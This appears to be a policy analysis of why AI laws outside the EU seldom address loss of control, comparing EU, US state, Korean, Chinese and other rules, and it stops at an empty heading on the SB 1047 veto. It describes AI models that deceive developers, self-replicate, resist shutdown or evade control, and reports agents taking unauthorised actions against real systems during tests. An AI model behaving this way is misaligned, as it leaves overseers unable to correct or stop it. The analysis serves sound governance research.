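# Why AI laws outside the European Union say so little about loss of control

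## What a loss-of-control provision is, and five explanations for its absence

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce this risk. Most AI laws elsewhere do not mention it. Three US states include it in their laws, but none requires developers to be able to shut a model down. Governments have discussed the risk at international summits since 2023, so its absence from most of their laws needs explaining.

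The models at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie other systems, such as chatbots. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

### What counts as loss of control

Two definitions are particularly influential in policy because governments, companies and researchers all contributed to them. One comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the passage in full. The Code also lists possible sources of the risk, including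 misalignment (a model pursuing aims that people did not intend), deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and the building or improving of AI systems without human involvement.

The other definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

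The difference lies in that last condition. Suppose a model evades its developer's attempts to stop it for an afternoon, and engineers then easily cut it off. That would count as loss of control under the Code's wording but not under the Report's. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed the same difference between the Code and the Report's previous edition, and found no agreed definition in the AI literature. Other industries' definitions didn't help, since the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path in aviation and a skid away from the driver's intended line in the car industry. They instead propose three degrees: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophe such as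 human extinction.

Definitions can also be too wide. Stix and colleagues quote a 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would count a system operating beyond its intended scope as a loss of control, which would cover many ordinary software faults. The Code's wording seems the most workable of the three for comparing statutes. A test of permanence would exclude laws about incidents that developers manage to contain, and the Senate bill's test would include much of general product safety law.

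Misuse differs from loss of control because the system remains under human control, as when someone uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues therefore class loss of control as a malfunction and cover malicious use in a separate section. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for the Bletchley summit, also listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms separately. The categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But a law that only stops malicious users from getting dangerous answers does not address a model that acts against everyone's wishes.

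Loss of control also differs from a wrong decision about one person. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who qualifies. The bank can still correct the software or turn it off. The applicant needs an automated-decision right, meaning a right to an explanation, to challenge the result, or to have a human review it. Many AI laws grant a right of this kind, often under the heading of "human oversight", which makes it easy to mistake for a safeguard against loss of control. But a bank clerk's review of a loan application depends on the bank still being in control of its software.

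Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The sources listed in the Code, which include deception and self-replication, point to the active kind, as do the provisions below.

### Four kinds of provision

A loss-of-control provision is any legal text that addresses this risk. There are four kinds, and one law may combine several. The examples are invented.

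- A naming clause puts loss of control on the list of risks or incidents that a law covers. Example: "'Critical incident' includes any event in which a frontier model escapes its developer's control and injures a person."
- An assessment duty makes a developer examine the risk and say how it reduces it. Example: "Before release, a developer shall test whether the model can evade human control and shall publish its safeguards."
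- A shutdown duty makes somebody keep the technical ability to stop a model or system. Example: "A developer shall at all times be able to stop every copy of the model that it operates."
- A halting power lets a public authority stop the development, release or use of a model. Example: "The regulator may order a developer to suspend training or to withdraw a model from the market."

A shutdown duty requires developers to be able to shut a model down, while a halting power lets officials order them to do so. Either can exist without the other. A regulator might lawfully order a stop that the developer can't carry out, for instance because the developer has published the model and thousands of copies run on other people's machines. Without a halting power, a developer that is able to shut its model down may still choose not to.

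A naming clause requires the least, and its effect depends mostly on the duty attached to it, such as a duty to report incidents. The number of laws that mention loss of control would therefore be a poor measure of how much protection they give.

### The European baseline

The EU has provisions of all four kinds, in three articles of the 2024 AI Act and one voluntary code. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The amendments do not change the wording of the three articles, but they delay the date from which one of them applies.

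That one is Article 14, on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which are those used in sensitive fields such as employment, education, migration or biometrics, and those that serve as safety components in certain products. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it in use and, "as appropriate and proportionate", interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This shutdown duty is binding, but its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in a particular use, and a frontier model does not become a high-risk system by being powerful.

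Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the Omnibus, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields, sixteen months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit the duty for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. For machinery, the oversight requirements will come from the EU's machinery regulation instead.

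Article 55 is the one aimed at developers of frontier models, and it applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this class. Providers must evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" and report serious incidents, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. Systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines it, is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Neither the article nor the definition contains the phrase "loss of control".

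The Code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code is voluntary. Its chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe the safety chapter as a way of complying with some of the Act's obligations, which leaves room for other ways. A company that declines to sign still has to meet Article 55, and would have a hard time arguing that loss of control is not a systemic risk when the Code lists it as one. Strictly, though, every provider covered by Article 55 must assess systemic risk, but the Code's explicit mention of loss of control guides only those who sign. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’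 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that providers of models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose penalties on anyone before 2 August 2026.

The halting power is in Article 93, which has applied since that same day in August 2026, according to the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission holds this power and may "request" a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Commentators often attribute the power to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers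 commitments there to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Providers must comply with these requests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act) that treats them as a means of enforcement, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. A serious limit is that the power concerns models that a company is selling or releasing in the EU. It does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run or to stop a company from using an unreleased model in its own laboratories.

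The Omnibus adds a related power over finished systems. When the same company or corporate group makes both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now enforces the Act against that system, with some exceptions. It can keep the system off the market or order its recall. A developer's own chatbot could come under this rule, while the model underneath stays under Article 93.

EU law therefore does less about loss of control than the usual contrast between Europe and everyone else suggests. Its stop-button requirement covers the wrong class of product for this purpose and is not yet in force. Frontier developers have a binding duty, but it is written in general terms, and the Code that names loss of control as a risk is voluntary. Still, for companies that sign the Code, the two together work as a loss-of-control regime backed by fines.

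### Five explanations and what each would lead one to expect

Each of the five explanations is a claim about causes, and each could be true of some countries and false of others.

The first explanation is that AI laws inherited their approach from data protection law, the rules on how organisations may use information about people. On this account, legislators built AI laws from existing statutes and regulators because that was easier than starting afresh, a pattern political scientists call path dependence. Data protection law deals with harm to an identifiable person, so AI laws based on it included rights over automated decisions but had no obvious place for a model that nobody can stop.

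Competition for AI investment differs from the other explanations because it assumes that someone considered imposing duties on frontier developers. Governments leave these duties out, or remove them from drafts, because they fear that companies and data centres will go elsewhere. This fear should have grown with the deregulatory turn, the shift of many governments after 2024 from restraining AI risks to removing obstacles to investment.

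A third possibility is that governments accept that the risk is real but prefer to handle it without legislation, through company promises and AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and usually have no power over the developers. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. They judged that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. This evidence fits the explanation, but it would fit equally well if voluntary promises were an early step toward legislation.

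Another explanation is that officials lack the expertise to write a workable rule or check whether anyone obeys it, so they leave the subject alone. This is difficult even for specialists. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains hard to assess at what point a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory measures. But if the world's specialists cannot fix that point, every country faces the same problem, which therefore cannot explain why some legislate and others don't. Lack of expertise could explain the difference only if some governments have more expertise than others.

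Finally, legislators may doubt that the risk is real, or think it too remote to justify a law. Even specialists disagree about how likely it is. Stix and colleagues worry that confusion over definitions could add to this doubt, because it encourages people to call events "loss of control" when they fall well short of it.

| Explanation | Expected if true | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from data protection law | AI laws that reuse data protection's terms, rights and regulators; loss-of-control provisions mainly in laws written afresh for frontier models | Provisions in laws that grew out of data protection; the same gap where there was no such law to copy |
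| Competition for AI investment | Drafts that lost a provision after companies objected or after the deregulatory turn; officials who give investment as the reason | Gaps that predate the pressure; provisions that survived strong industry opposition |
| Preference for voluntary commitments | Governments that name the risk in summit texts and leave it out of bills; ministers who cite company promises as a reason to wait | Gaps where no commitments exist; commitments that legislators turn into law |
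| Lack of expertise | Provisions where regulators have technical staff; elsewhere, laws that leave the details to later rules | Well-staffed governments without provisions; thinly staffed ones with them |
| Doubt that the risk is real | Debates that dismiss the risk as speculative; bills that keep bioweapons and drop loss of control | Opponents who accept the risk and object only to cost or method |

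All five proposed causes were present to some degree in the EU, which adopted a loss-of-control regime anyway. The EU has one of the world's best-known data protection laws, and the Omnibus's recitals refer to enhancing competitiveness and innovation. The EU relies on a voluntary code for the detail. In 2026, it was still stating in another recital that the AI Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It also legislated while experts disagreed. None of the five explanations is therefore sufficient in its simple form. Each would also need to identify what was stronger elsewhere, or what outweighed the proposed cause in Europe.

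### Why an absence is hard to explain

A legislature may leave a clause out of a statute because it rejected the clause, postponed it or never thought of it, and the enacted text looks the same in each case. One can usually trace an enacted clause through drafts, amendments and votes, but a missing clause may not appear in any of them.

Rejection leaves the best evidence, such as an earlier version of the bill that contains the clause, or a governor's veto message. Postponement tends to show in review dates and in powers to make rules later. If nobody thought of the clause, the record will be empty, but an empty record is weak evidence of inattention because an official may have removed the clause before anyone published a draft.

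Ignorance can be partly checked as an explanation by looking at what a government knew when it legislated. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 referred to "issues of control" at the frontier of AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, Japan and South Korea, later nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a whole section on loss of control. Simple ignorance is a poor explanation for a law that one of these governments wrote afterwards. The legislature may still have been unaware of the risk, because people who attend summits seldom draft bills.

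Even a well-documented decision can fit more than one cause. The delay to Article 14 looks like a concession to business, and perhaps it was, but it also fits the explanation from expertise. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission first proposed to tie the new dates to the availability of technical standards and compliance tools. The Council and Parliament replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, but the original proposal suggests that the means of compliance were not ready. The same revision left the frontier duties in Article 55 unchanged. If fear of losing AI developers had been the main motive, one might have expected those duties to be relaxed first.

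A law can cover loss of control without using those words. They do not appear in Article 55, but the EU covers the subject through a broad phrase in the statute and a specific one in guidance. Other countries may do the same, so their guidance needs reading too. A statute on a narrow subject such as faked images has no reason to mention loss of control, even if its title includes "artificial intelligence". Only absences in laws that cover general-purpose or frontier models, or that are meant to govern AI as a whole, call for an explanation.

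## What enacted laws outside the EU say

California, New York and Illinois have the clearest examples outside the EU of laws that bind frontier developers and mention loss of control. South Korea's law binds developers but doesn't mention loss of control, while China mentions it in guidance. Most other places mention it only in advice or in rules for the government's own use of AI, if at all.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

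*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering nineteen countries and territories plus the EU. It defines "AI middle powers" as places that are influential as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. A place met the second condition if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada were close calls because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing power put both companies below the threshold.

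Five researchers divided up the jurisdictions and spent June and July 2026 searching official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and regulators' guidance. They did not accept summaries or press reports as sources. A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or if it had working provisions on a risk specific to such models. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks, so a law about AI in general could enter the dataset because of a single provision on loss of control. The researchers defined loss of control broadly, to include systems that resist oversight or recursively improve themselves.

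From each qualifying text, the team extracted every section on four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and watching for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped extract about four fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The team also recorded a "confirmed absence" for each area where nobody found a relevant provision. A researcher first had to search every class of source for the jurisdiction and then put the findings to an outside expert. The dataset has 205 confirmed absences and 382 provisions.

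This procedure is better than the one most legal surveys use, but it confirms absences by area, not by risk. For example, the team established that Canada has no duty to report serious incidents. It did not separately certify that Canada has no text on loss of control, and the phrase is not among the paper's example search terms. The conclusion that a country's laws do not address loss of control is therefore an inference from what the recorded provisions cover, though the automatic-entry rule makes it fairly safe.

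The 382 provisions come from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Eleven risk-assessment provisions mention loss of control, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights. Five of the eleven apply before a model's release, and all five come from the EU. Another four place the duty on a public authority, which may be useful but requires nothing of the company that builds the model.

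Provisions on testing whether people can stop or override a system are rarer still. Schwab and colleagues found four among 136 on evaluation. Three are in the 2026 AI Assessment Framework of the Australian state of New South Wales, and one is in India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines. The New South Wales framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. It also covers real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. A government circular requires state agencies to use the framework.

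As written, this is the closest thing to a shutdown duty that the study found outside the EU, and it is more specific about misbehaving models than much of the EU's legislation. But it covers only the state's own use of AI. If an agency switches off its chatbot, the underlying model keeps running for everyone else. India's guidelines, which have no legal force, call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own.

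The prohibitions are less relevant to loss of control than they first appear. Nearly three quarters of those that the team classed under loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). That classification is generous, because the Emirati texts are ethics principles against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, and a system can deceive a customer while its operator remains fully in control of it.

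The UAE has one binding text that comes close to addressing loss of control. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial rules, restricts the commercial use of autonomous systems through its 2023 data protection regulations, and one of the conditions concerns retaining control of the system. The restriction applies to businesses that deploy AI in the zone. It does not require frontier developers to assess whether their models could escape, but it shows that a data protection regulator can write a rule about control.

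Most of the other binding provisions outside the EU are in narrow laws, so it is not surprising that they don't cover loss of control. Britain's twelve are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act. Brazil's eighteen are in criminal, judicial and electoral instruments, India's are in rules for online intermediaries, and Peru's are in a criminal statute.

### What the study leaves out

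The study excludes the United States and China, and it doesn't cover defence or national security, so its counts would not include a military rule on keeping weapons systems under human control. It also leaves out voluntary company commitments and court rulings. The sample isn't random, and it omits some countries that have passed general AI laws, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

The scope test excluded some laws that matter for this question. It excludes any general AI statute that neither defines general-purpose AI nor addresses a risk specific to it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, was excluded for this reason. The researchers checked its text and found neither loss of control nor weapons assistance in it. Japan passed a law to promote AI in 2025, but the study lists no binding text for Japan, presumably for the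 same reason. If so, these exclusions are evidence that neither text addresses loss of control, because a provision on it would have qualified either one for the dataset.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the finding that the EU covers those categories most fully is partly circular. The count of eleven does not depend on the Act, because the team took its definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report* and from an expert meeting, the Athens Roundtable. But the attention to formal risk assessment before release probably comes from the Act. A country that dealt with the risk in a quite different way, for example through liability after an accident, would score poorly.

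The study also leaves out duties to report near misses, because it counts a reporting duty only if it applies once serious harm has happened. If a model evaded its developer's controls and engineers caught it before it did any damage, a duty to report that event would not be counted. Such reports may be the most useful kind.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are nearly the same. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one in force as of early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the governor of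 Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the legislature largely modelled it on the other two.

All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Loss of control appears in three places in each law. The first is the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades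 "the control of its frontier developer or user". The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same clause on evading control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the others.

Loss of control also appears in the list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. They must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a lapse that engineers quickly corrected would count. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a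 materially increased catastrophic risk.

Of the two clauses, only the deception clause can apply when nobody is hurt. Schwab and colleagues, citing earlier work by Gomez and colleagues, count the lack of a duty to report near misses among SB 53's gaps. The deception clause comes close to being such a duty, but its conditions are strict, and it doesn't cover an agent that openly does something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. If a similar event at a developer covered by SB 53 caused no death or injury, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer and the deception indicated a risk of catastrophe.

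Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The third place is the safety framework that each large developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement goes further than the EU's halting power, which concerns models on the market, because it also covers models that the developer has never released. The developer must also send the state a summary of any such assessment, by default every three months.

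The Illinois, California and New York laws all seem to require large developers to assess their models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reads the Illinois law this way because a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments and their results when it releases a model. California and New York have the same publication rule. But Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, points out in the chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, which leaves open how much testing a company must do. The developer also sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous and must then follow what it wrote, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments to meet.

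Illinois also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, when the state's framework duty begins. METR explains that the auditor examines whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

None of the three laws has a shutdown duty. A company could promise in its framework to keep a working off switch, and would risk a fine if it broke that promise, but it doesn't have to make the promise.

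These laws don't include a power to halt a model either, although two provisions resemble one. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licensing body, the state does not judge the model before accepting the statement, which lists owners, addresses and contact people. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, as Gluck notes, and a court might conceivably use that power to hold back a release until the developer published its documents. But the order would rest on a breach of the act, and a developer can comply fully with the act while running a dangerous model.

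The main sanction in all three states is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

### South Korea's general duty

South Korea is the hardest case to classify. According to Schwab and colleagues, it is the only jurisdiction in their sample that chose on its own to place binding obligations on providers of general-purpose AI. The AI Basic Act of January 2025, which they call the Framework Act, requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. A decree of January 2026 sets a computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

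The Korean class covers only models that meet the compute threshold and two other conditions, a test of whether the model is state of the art and a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside this class but under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can try to rebut.

The Korean Act does not mention catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues found that its assessment duties refer to risks in general and to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The team had no fluent Korean reader and relied on an AI translation, which it checked by translating the text back and consulting experts. The translation seems unlikely to have missed a whole category of risk, but a broad Korean phrase could cover more than its English version does.

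A general duty to assess risk, like Korea's, could include loss of control. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act doesn't use the phrase either, and a Korean developer that took its duty seriously would presumably ask whether it could still stop its model. But the guidance differs, since Schwab and colleagues record no Korean counterpart to the EU's Code of Practice. A Korean company could carefully assess risks to public health and financial stability, never consider whether its model might evade control, and still have a good argument that it had complied.

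Korea's law may become more specific. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a notification for operators of models above the threshold, which could partly fill a gap in incident reporting. For now, the law requires an assessment that may cover loss of control, but it doesn't mention loss of control by name.

The study's abstract says that only the EU has binding evaluation duties for model developers, but its chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as another. This inconsistency does not affect the risk-management duty, which the study treats as binding throughout.

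### China's rules and China's guidance

China hosts frontier developers and has regulated AI repeatedly since early on. Its broadest binding rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover unlawful content, training data, discrimination, intellectual property and personal information. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation, but the violations concern those subjects, not the loss of human control over a model.

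An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision, but its wording is too general to count as a loss-of-control provision.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre issued in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its guiding principles. The first version, issued in 2024, had already raised the possibility of AI one day competing with humans for control. The Framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

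Of these general Chinese texts, only the non-binding ones address loss of control. China also regulates AI through many narrower measures and technical standards, and a clause in one of them could change this conclusion. Even so, ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for its absence from the binding rules, since Chinese officials have described it in their own guidance.

### The four kinds of provision compared

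In the table, "none" means no provision is aimed at this risk. A regulator may still have general powers it could use.

| Jurisdiction | Naming clause | Assessment duty | Shutdown duty | Halting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In the voluntary Code | Binding, in general terms | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Commission, over models on the market |
| California | Binding | Binding; developer sets the thresholds | None | None |
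| New York | Binding from 2027 | Binding from 2027, on the same model | None | None; injunctions for breaches of the act |
| Illinois | Binding from 2027 | Binding from 2028, with yearly audits | None | None |
| South Korea | None | Binding, but does not mention the risk | None | None |
| China | In guidance | None in the general binding rules | None in the general binding rules | Suspension of services, for other violations |
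| New South Wales | In a framework for state agencies | Agencies test the systems they use | Kill switches, for agencies' own systems | None |
| India | In guidelines | One control test, in guidelines | None | None |
| UAE | In ethics principles, loosely | None on developers | None on developers; a control condition for some deployers in one free zone | None |
| United Kingdom | In guidance | Government monitors risks itself | None | None |
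| Brazil, Canada, Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan | None apparent in binding law | None apparent in binding law | None apparent in binding law | None apparent in binding law |

The table's right-hand columns have fewer entries than the left-hand ones. Governments that address loss of control mostly ask companies to describe, assess or report it. Even the EU does not legally require companies to be able to stop a frontier model.

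### Is there anybody at home to regulate?

Most of the places with empty rows host no frontier developer, a fact missing from the five explanations. This suggests a sixth explanation, that their legislators see nobody to regulate. Unlike competition for investment, this explanation doesn't depend on legislators fearing that they will drive a company away.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the best-known argument along these lines, in essays such as *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, he argues that the EU's AI Act is the leading attempt to govern frontier AI from outside, but its implementation has been delayed repeatedly and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements won't help, because the US government treats control over AI development at home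 as a strategic necessity. Europe once regulated foreign technology companies while few people in Washington were paying attention, which is no longer possible. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how AI is used within their borders. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

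Leicht is giving advice, not explaining past legislation. But if legislators had already reasoned as he does, we would expect laws aimed at users of AI and few aimed at the companies that build it. The study found roughly this pattern. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Nearly half of the risk-assessment provisions make a public authority responsible for the assessment. Schwab and colleagues think these jurisdictions have, in effect, already made the shift Leicht recommends.

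Schwab and colleagues cite a plausible argument by Christoph for why AI law may not spread from Europe as data protection law did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with European law and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. A small country that demands a risk assessment may therefore get a document but no change to the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a rule might eventually force changes to the model. Those are the models at issue here, so the argument is at its weakest in explaining why laws outside the EU rarely address loss of control.

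The evidence against the explanation is stronger. The most obvious counterexample is the EU, which has no frontier developer by the study's test but has the fullest set of provisions in the table. South Korea also has no frontier developer by that test, but it still regulates developers.

The researchers chose only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so the lack of one cannot explain why the twenty in the study differ from one another. Testing whether it matters would require comparing them with countries that have developers, and there are only two, the United States and China. In the United States, California has legislated. China has addressed loss of control only in guidance, so having a developer evidently doesn't guarantee a binding rule.

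Illinois and New York don't fit the explanation well either. METR lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that the two states' laws cover, and none of the four has its headquarters in either state. The Illinois law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates there "in whole or in part". A legislature can regulate a company based elsewhere by setting rules for what it sells locally, as countries do with imported cars and medicines.

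Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have no developer, but all four have bills that would place mandatory duties on AI providers. None of the bills has passed. Their drafters plainly thought there was somebody to regulate, so the question for these countries is why the bills have stalled.

Having no AI developer can also give a country reason to pass more demanding laws. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that countries badly placed for an AI-driven economy might want to slow AI down. A government with no national champion to protect also has less to lose from a strict rule. The four bills roughly fit this reasoning.

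A weaker version of the explanation may still hold, in which what matters is whether a government can enforce a rule against a developer, wherever the company has its headquarters. The attorney general of Illinois can sue an American company in an American court, and the EU can threaten fines in a market that few companies would abandon. A regulator in Nairobi has neither advantage. This would explain the laws in Illinois and the EU, and why some governments prefer to regulate the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI. It fits Japan and Brazil less well, since both are large markets. Reed reports that Leicht also argues that allied middle powers should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. If they do, their laws may provide a direct test of the explanation.

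Even the weaker version explains only where governments place their duties, not which risks those duties cover. South Korea decided it could regulate frontier developers, and it set a threshold and wrote a binding duty to assess risk. Adding loss of control to the risks developers must consider would have taken a few words, and the lack of a domestic developer does not explain why nobody added them.

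## What US bills contained and what was struck out

The text of South Korea's law does not show whether anyone considered covering loss of control, but successive drafts of some other laws do. The fullest record comes from US states, beginning with a shutdown requirement that California's legislature passed in 2024. The governor vetoed the bill, and no state has enacted such a requirement since.

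### The full shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It also covered some fine-tuned models, which are existing models retrained for a further purpose. An early draft required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A developer could end this duty by making a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for error and for later modifications.

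The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a later draft with the changes marked, renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The new name implied less about the model's safety, but the exemption still ended the shutdown duty. Developers without an exemption would have had to send an annual certification to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

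Later amendments removed the exemption. In a late version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, and developers also needed a written safety and security protocol before training. These changes made the bill stricter, but the final definition of a full shutdown covered only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that had published its model would therefore not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

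According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The first complaint is weak against the final wording, which covered only what the developer controlled, since a company can ordinarily stop a program on machines it controls. The second is stronger, because a developer planning to publish a model might have feared that a court would read "control" broadly, or that the rest of the bill would hold it responsible for what others did with the copies.

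SB 1047 did not list loss of control among the catastrophic harms it aimed to prevent. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules, the Washington think tank CSIS summarises those harms as mass casualties from certain weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage by other means, and grave harm to public safety and security. The bill's incident-reporting rules did cover a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this increased the risk of such harm.

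California legislators had heard of the risk, so ignorance cannot explain what the state did next. In June 2024, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for members of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The Senate had by then passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

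### The veto and the expert report

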